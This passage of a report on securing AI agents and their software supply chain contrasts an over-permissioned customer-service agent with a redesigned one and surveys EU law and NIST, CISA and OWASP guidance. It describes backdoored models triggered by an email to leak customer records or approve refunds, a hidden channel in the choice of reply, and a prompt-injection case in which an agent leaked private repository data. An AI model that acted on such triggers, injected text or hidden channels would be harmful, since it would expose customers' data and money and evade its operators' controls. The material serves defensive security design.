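| Order database | The agent can read every order | A lookup program retrieves one customer's orders at a time |
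| Payment service | The agent's key can refund any order | A refund program pays only to the original card, once per item and up to its price. A person approves anything above £30 |
| Build job | Runs on a machine that holds the agent's credentials | Runs in a temporary environment and cannot request tokens. A separate job publishes the result |
| Skill and instruction files | Any program in the project folder can change them | The company's own copies, which the agent and its packages can only read |

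The form has three fields: which item the complaint is about, whether to offer a refund, and which of 12 prepared replies to send. Complaints that do not fit the form go to a person. The refund program also pays out no more than £300 a day without approval. These limits make the agent less flexible, and customers will sometimes get a stiff answer.

In the old version, a compromised package that the framework depends on sends all three credentials to the attacker, who can then search the mailbox, copy the order database and issue refunds. The package can also rewrite the instruction file of the developers' coding assistant.

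In the new version, the package must be on the approved list before it can run. It first runs in a build environment that has no production credentials and can contact only the mirror. Later it runs beside the model, again without credentials or an internet connection. It can still change the form that the model fills in, and so cause wrong replies or refunds. The company has to build the refund program in a separate job, or the package could alter it and remove its limits.

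The developers' own computers need similar protection. If someone tries out the package on a laptop that holds the company's passwords, the redesigned agent does not protect those passwords. The developers should test new packages in a temporary environment that cannot read the files on their computers.

In the old version, a backdoored model can send other customers' records to the attacker when it reads an email containing the trigger. If it issues refunds instead, the possible loss depends on what the payment key allows. With 5,000 refundable orders averaging £40, the loss could reach £200,000.

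In the new version, the trigger still reaches the model, but the model has no tool for looking up other customers. It starts afresh with each email, so it has no earlier customer's data to reveal. Its choice among 12 replies could carry at most about 3.6 bits of hidden information (log₂ 12), and only about the purchases of the customer who receives the reply. The model can approve bad refunds, but only up to £300 a day unless a person approves more. The company would notice the pattern only if somebody looked, so one of the developers should check the refund total each day.

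In the old version, an attacker who sends a hostile email can use the agent's replies to extract customer data or a password reset link. A well-trained model may refuse, but the company's safety depends on the model refusing every time.

In the new version, an email that completely misleads the model can do no more than a backdoor could. Password resets go to a mailbox that the agent cannot read. If the attacker forges a customer's address, the reply and any refund go to the real customer. A dishonest customer can still falsely report a broken saucepan and get up to £30 back, as could happen with human staff.

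The refund program is now the most valuable target because it holds the payment key. Its developers can keep it short and use few packages, but it probably needs the payment service's own library. If an attacker compromises that library, they can use the key directly and ignore every limit written in the refund program. The company should also set the daily limit at the payment service, if the service allows it, because malicious code on the company's machines cannot change a limit that the refund key has no permission to edit.

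## What do security standards and laws require, and what do they miss?

The kitchenware company chose to redesign its agent. European product security law would have allowed the original, which kept three credentials in one file, because that law covers software supplied to others and the company built the agent for its own use. Data protection law does require the company to keep its customers' personal data secure, but largely lets it decide how.

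Other companies face more rules, which differ widely in legal force. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act and AI Act are binding. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publish official guidance, which is optional unless a contract or another rule requires it. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common security risks, has no official authority.

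### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires of manufacturers

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network and are supplied commercially on the EU market. Most duties fall on the manufacturer, meaning whoever markets the product under their own name, even for free. If the kitchenware company sold its agent to other shops as a program, it would become a manufacturer. The act would probably not apply if the company offered the agent only as a cloud service, because it covers remote services only when a product needs them to work. A separate directive, NIS2, covers cloud providers, but generally only medium-sized or larger ones.

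A manufacturer must exercise due diligence on components from third parties, including open-source packages that nobody sells. The act suggests four checks and expects manufacturers to use one or more of them, depending on the risk:

- whether the component carries the CE marking, by which its maker declares that it meets the act's requirements
- whether it receives regular security updates
- whether public databases list any vulnerabilities in it
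- whether it passes additional security tests.

These checks catch neglected software better than malicious software. LiteLLM had a long history of updates when attackers published version 1.82.8, and no database could list the problem before somebody noticed it. Only additional tests could have caught it in the first hour. The CE marking is also weaker evidence than it may appear, since manufacturers can assess most ordinary products themselves.

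Manufacturers must also handle vulnerabilities in the whole product, including its components, for at least five years, or for its expected period of use if that is shorter. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component must report it to the maintainer and share any fix it has written. The manufacturer must deal with the flaw even if the maintainer has abandoned the project.

The act requires a bill of materials, but the list has to cover only top-level dependencies. If a product's agent framework installed LiteLLM automatically, the list could therefore omit LiteLLM and still comply. According to the minutes of the European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity* (2026), these lists serve only to handle vulnerabilities under the act. However, the act also lets authorities request them to estimate how much the EU depends on particular components.

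Most of these duties begin on 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then are generally exempt unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them. The Commission published guidance on the act on 27 July 2026. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) describes the guidance as non-binding but likely to be consulted by the authorities that enforce the act.

### Reporting duties since September 2026

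Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, as well as severe incidents. Severe incidents include anything that has put malicious code into a product or a user's systems, or could do so. Manufacturers report through a single online platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

| Deadline | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
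|---|---|---|
| 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | Early warning | Early warning, including whether an attack is suspected |
| 72 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | Details and any protective measures | First assessment and any protective measures |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix becoming available | Within a month of the 72-hour report |

The reporting duty also applies to older products. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, it continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product, but manufacturers do not have to search their old products for problems.

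The attack on Tensorlake in October 2026 came after these rules took effect. Tensorlake's npm package is free, but it connects developers to a commercial service, and the act treats software as commercial if it helps its maker earn money from other services. Tensorlake therefore probably had to report the attack if it supplied the package in the EU. Another manufacturer whose product contained the malicious version would also have had to report it.

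Reporting within 24 hours could not have stopped the first installations of a release that was removed the same day. It can still help victims, who may need to replace stolen credentials and repair altered assistant settings. Manufacturers must also tell affected users, but the publisher of an npm package usually doesn't know who has installed it, so it may only be able to issue a public warning.

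Small companies may struggle to meet the deadlines. In an ENISA survey of small and medium-sized businesses in early 2026, the weakest area was incident response and managing products over their lifetime. The act still requires micro and small enterprises to meet the 24-hour deadline, but exempts them from fines for missing it.

### Open-source maintainers and registries

The Cyber Resilience Act places no manufacturer's duties on a volunteer who publishes a package without making money from it, or on someone who contributes code to a project that others are responsible for. Regular releases do not make a project commercial, nor do donations that only cover costs.

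The act creates a category with lighter duties, the open-source software steward, for organisations such as foundations that give lasting support to software intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, who cannot fine them. TechTarget says stewards have had to report since September 2026, but that date is questionable because the article that extends reporting to them takes effect with most of the act in December 2027.

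Under the act, merely hosting packages on an open registry does not count as supplying them on the market, so a registry such as PyPI has no duty to inspect what users upload. It would have duties as a distributor only if it supplied the software commercially.

The act also lets the Commission set up voluntary security attestations for open-source projects, and the companies that use a project could pay for its attestation. In June 2026 the Commission was still waiting for a final report on how to design them.

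### The AI Act and the largest models

The AI Act places separate duties on providers of the largest general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later.

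The kitchenware company's model is probably well below the threshold. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter for each training token. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations, or about 7 per cent of the threshold. Meta put the largest version at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which exceeds the threshold.

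The duty mainly concerns theft and unauthorised access before a model's release. Providers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code's security measures for a model's weights end once the provider publishes the weights for download. Published weights no longer need protection from theft, but the code does not help people who download a copy from somewhere else check whether it is genuine.

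The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, are more relevant to backdoors. They include protection against poisoned training data and tampered pre-trained components, but they do not apply yet. Once they do, a product that is also covered by the Cyber Resilience Act can meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act and demonstrating the required level of protection in its EU declaration of conformity. It must still meet the AI Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and robustness. As of June 2026, the European Commission aimed to publish guidance on how the two laws fit together by the end of the year.

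### NIST's guidance on models and agents

NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A, 2024) extends an older guide to secure programming. It is for organisations that make models, build systems with them or buy those systems. It recommends checking where an acquired model came from and whether anyone has altered it, and testing the model for malicious content before use. It also recommends protecting the model's weights from unauthorised changes and monitoring its inputs and outputs once it is in use. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that commissioned the document, but it remains a final NIST publication.

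This advice is sound and covers more of the problems in this field than most of the other texts do. However, current methods cannot fully deliver the model testing it recommends, because no available test can rule out a hidden trigger. The profile also appeared four months before the Model Context Protocol, so it offers little guidance on agents' tools.

NIST's control overlays could fill that gap. An overlay selects security measures from a general catalogue, SP 800-53, and adapts them to a particular use. The catalogue already includes least privilege, supply-chain checks and continuous monitoring. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* lists single agents and groups of agents among the planned uses. But in January 2026 the project had got only as far as an annotated outline, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), which covered predictive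 AI (models that classify or forecast). Even when the overlays are finished, organisations can choose how many of the suggestions to adopt.

In a separate NIST project on agents' identities, the draft paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a practical demonstration with existing technology. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, this could include OAuth and logs that trace each action to an agent and to the person who gave the agent its permissions. Such logs would have helped Drift's customers, whose services recorded a valid token without establishing who was using it. They would be less useful against a confused deputy, because a log could correctly show that the company's agent paid a refund with a developer's authorisation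 but omit whose email prompted the payment.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). In November 2026 NIST was still discussing that feedback and its next steps, so companies deciding which permissions to give an agent had no finished standard from this project.

### Official component lists and OWASP's risk lists

CISA and its G7 partners published minimum contents for an AI bill of materials in May 2026. TechInformed's *CISA, G7 partners outline minimum AI SBOM elements* lists seven groups of information: the document itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance. G7 (2026) recommends that AI developers and deployers use such a list but creates no new requirements.

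CISA treats this guidance as a supplement to its rules for ordinary software (Morgan Lewis, *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements*, 2026). CISA and its partners also updated those rules, in a document NSA (2026) announced on 29 July. The new version adds each component's hash and the stage at which the component list was made. The stage matters because a list made after installation can miss a component that ran and then disappeared, as one did in the TanStack attack.

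Separate international guidance on AI supply chains, first published in October 2025 and updated in March 2026, warns about risks from pre-trained models and outside datasets. Like the lists, this guidance is not legally binding on companies.

OWASP's lists are less formal but closer to how agents work. Its 2025 list for language-model applications includes a supply-chain entry, LLM03, that covers packages, pre-trained models and weak evidence of a model's origin. In December 2025, OWASP (2025) released a list for agents with a supply-chain entry, ASI04. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI04* describes ASI04 as extending LLM03 to components that an agent loads while it runs, such as models, tools, prompts and other agents.

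OWASP's risk categories are hard to separate, as its example for ASI04 shows. In the GitHub MCP exploit of 2025, researchers put instructions in a public issue, and an agent that read the issue leaked data from a private repository. Nobody had tampered with the GitHub tool, so the case could equally belong under prompt injection or excessive permissions.

### Does a downloaded model or a skill count as a component?

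Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a component is hardware or software intended for integration into a larger system, and software is the part of a system "which consists of computer code". A package clearly qualifies, but model weights are harder to classify because they are numbers that code reads. A publisher could argue that weights are data, and a regulator could reply that they determine what the program does as much as its code does. Any Python scripts in the model's folder are code either way.

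The same question arises even more clearly with a skill, because much of it may be plain English. Its scripts are code, but SKILL.md hardly fits the definition. Yet most of the weaknesses that Liu and colleagues found in malicious skills were in that file.

This uncertainty matters more to a model's publisher than to the company that sells the finished product, which has to assess the risks of the whole product whatever its parts are called. If weights count as software, a company that supplies them commercially is a manufacturer with duties of its own. It could not always rely on the special treatment of open-source software, which requires openly shared source code and a licence that permits free use and modification, because many open-weight models offer neither.

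| Text | Status in late 2026 | Downloaded model | Agent skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Binding. Reporting applies now, most other duties from December 2027 | Unclear for weights, yes for accompanying code | Yes for scripts, doubtful for written instructions |
| AI Act | Binding. Duties for the largest models apply now, those for high-risk systems later | Yes, with duties for the provider if it is large enough | Not a separate category |
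| NIST's SP 800-218A | Final, optional | Yes | Not mentioned by name |
| NIST's control overlays | Only an outline in January 2026 | Yes, in the planned uses | Depends on the overlays for agents |
| NIST's agent identity paper | Draft | Not its subject | Not its subject |
| CISA and G7 lists | Published, optional | Yes | No group of its own |
| OWASP's lists | Published, optional | Yes | Yes, as something an agent loads while running |

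### How the texts deal with the four questions

The next table compares what each text requires or recommends about origin, integrity, behaviour and authority. It leaves out the overlays because their contents are not settled.

| Text | Origin | Integrity | Behaviour | Authority | When evidence is needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Due diligence on components, with no compulsory signature | Protection of programs and settings from unauthorised changes | Security tests, as one possible check on components | General duties to prevent unauthorised access and limit damage | Before sale and during the support period |
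| AI Act, largest models | No means for users to check a copy | Protection of the model and its infrastructure | Testing by the provider | No limits on what a customer's agent can reach | Throughout the model's life, though weight security ends at open release under the code |
| NIST's SP 800-218A | Check the source of models and data | Check hashes or signatures | Test before use and monitor afterwards | Mostly access to the weights and development systems | Before and during use |
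| NIST's agent identity paper | Identify the agent, not its parts | Not its main subject | Log the agent's actions | Its main subject | During use |
| CISA and G7 lists | Name the suppliers | Record hashes | Record reported performance | Little | When somebody makes or updates the list |
| OWASP's lists | Check sources | Use signatures and fixed versions | Test and monitor | Covered by a separate entry on identity and privileges | Before and during use |

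The TanStack malware had valid signed provenance, so it could have passed the origin and integrity checks in any of these texts. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty would have helped only after somebody noticed the malware. A backdoored model can come with a complete G7 list, and the tests that NIST recommends would reveal the backdoor only if one of them included the trigger. A skill that changes after approval passes any check made only at installation. OWASP's agentic list is aimed at this kind of risk, but it is voluntary.

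### Who should be responsible?

People who agree on the risks can still disagree about who should have to deal with them. The argument for making registries and hubs responsible is that one change there protects everybody, including developers who never read security advice. GitHub's June 2026 cache rule, for example, closed an attack route that thousands of projects might otherwise have left open. A registry can also remove a malicious release for all future users within minutes.

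But a duty to inspect everything would be hard for registries to fulfil. PyPI's staff cannot review every new project by hand, and ClawHub's scanners rarely agree on which skills are suspicious. A registry that faced large fines might respond by shutting out newcomers. A narrower duty to verify publishers' identities and act quickly on credible reports seems more realistic.

Component makers know their own source code and training data best, and usually only they can fix a component for all its users at once. If they bear none of the cost when it causes harm, they have less reason to spend money on security. The EU largely accepts this argument for commercial makers. A companion directive also makes manufacturers liable for damage their defective products cause, even when they were not at fault.

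The argument is much weaker for unpaid volunteers, who may stop publishing if the work becomes a legal risk. Companies worry about the burden too. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, welcomed changes that made routine security fixes less likely to trigger disproportionate compliance work in its response, *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*. Duties on makers will not deter someone who deliberately publishes malware under a false name.

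The organisation that deploys the system decides what each component can reach. Registry operators and model publishers don't know that the kitchenware company's agent can issue refunds, and the company could cap them at £300 a day without anyone else's cooperation. The company also profits from the agent, while its customers bear much of the harm if their data leaks. But two developers cannot inspect every dependency, and thousands of small companies would waste effort by examining the same package separately.

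These arguments mostly concern different tasks, so it makes sense to divide the duties. Deployers are the natural choice to limit permissions because only they set them, but the Cyber Resilience Act leaves out companies that build agents for their own use. It also largely exempts registries and volunteers, understandably. If an attack like the one through the Paperclip skills happened after December 2027, the attacker would ignore the act, the registry could argue that it had only hosted the files, and a company that installed a skill for its own use would not be a manufacturer. The act might then require nobody to check whether the skill had changed.
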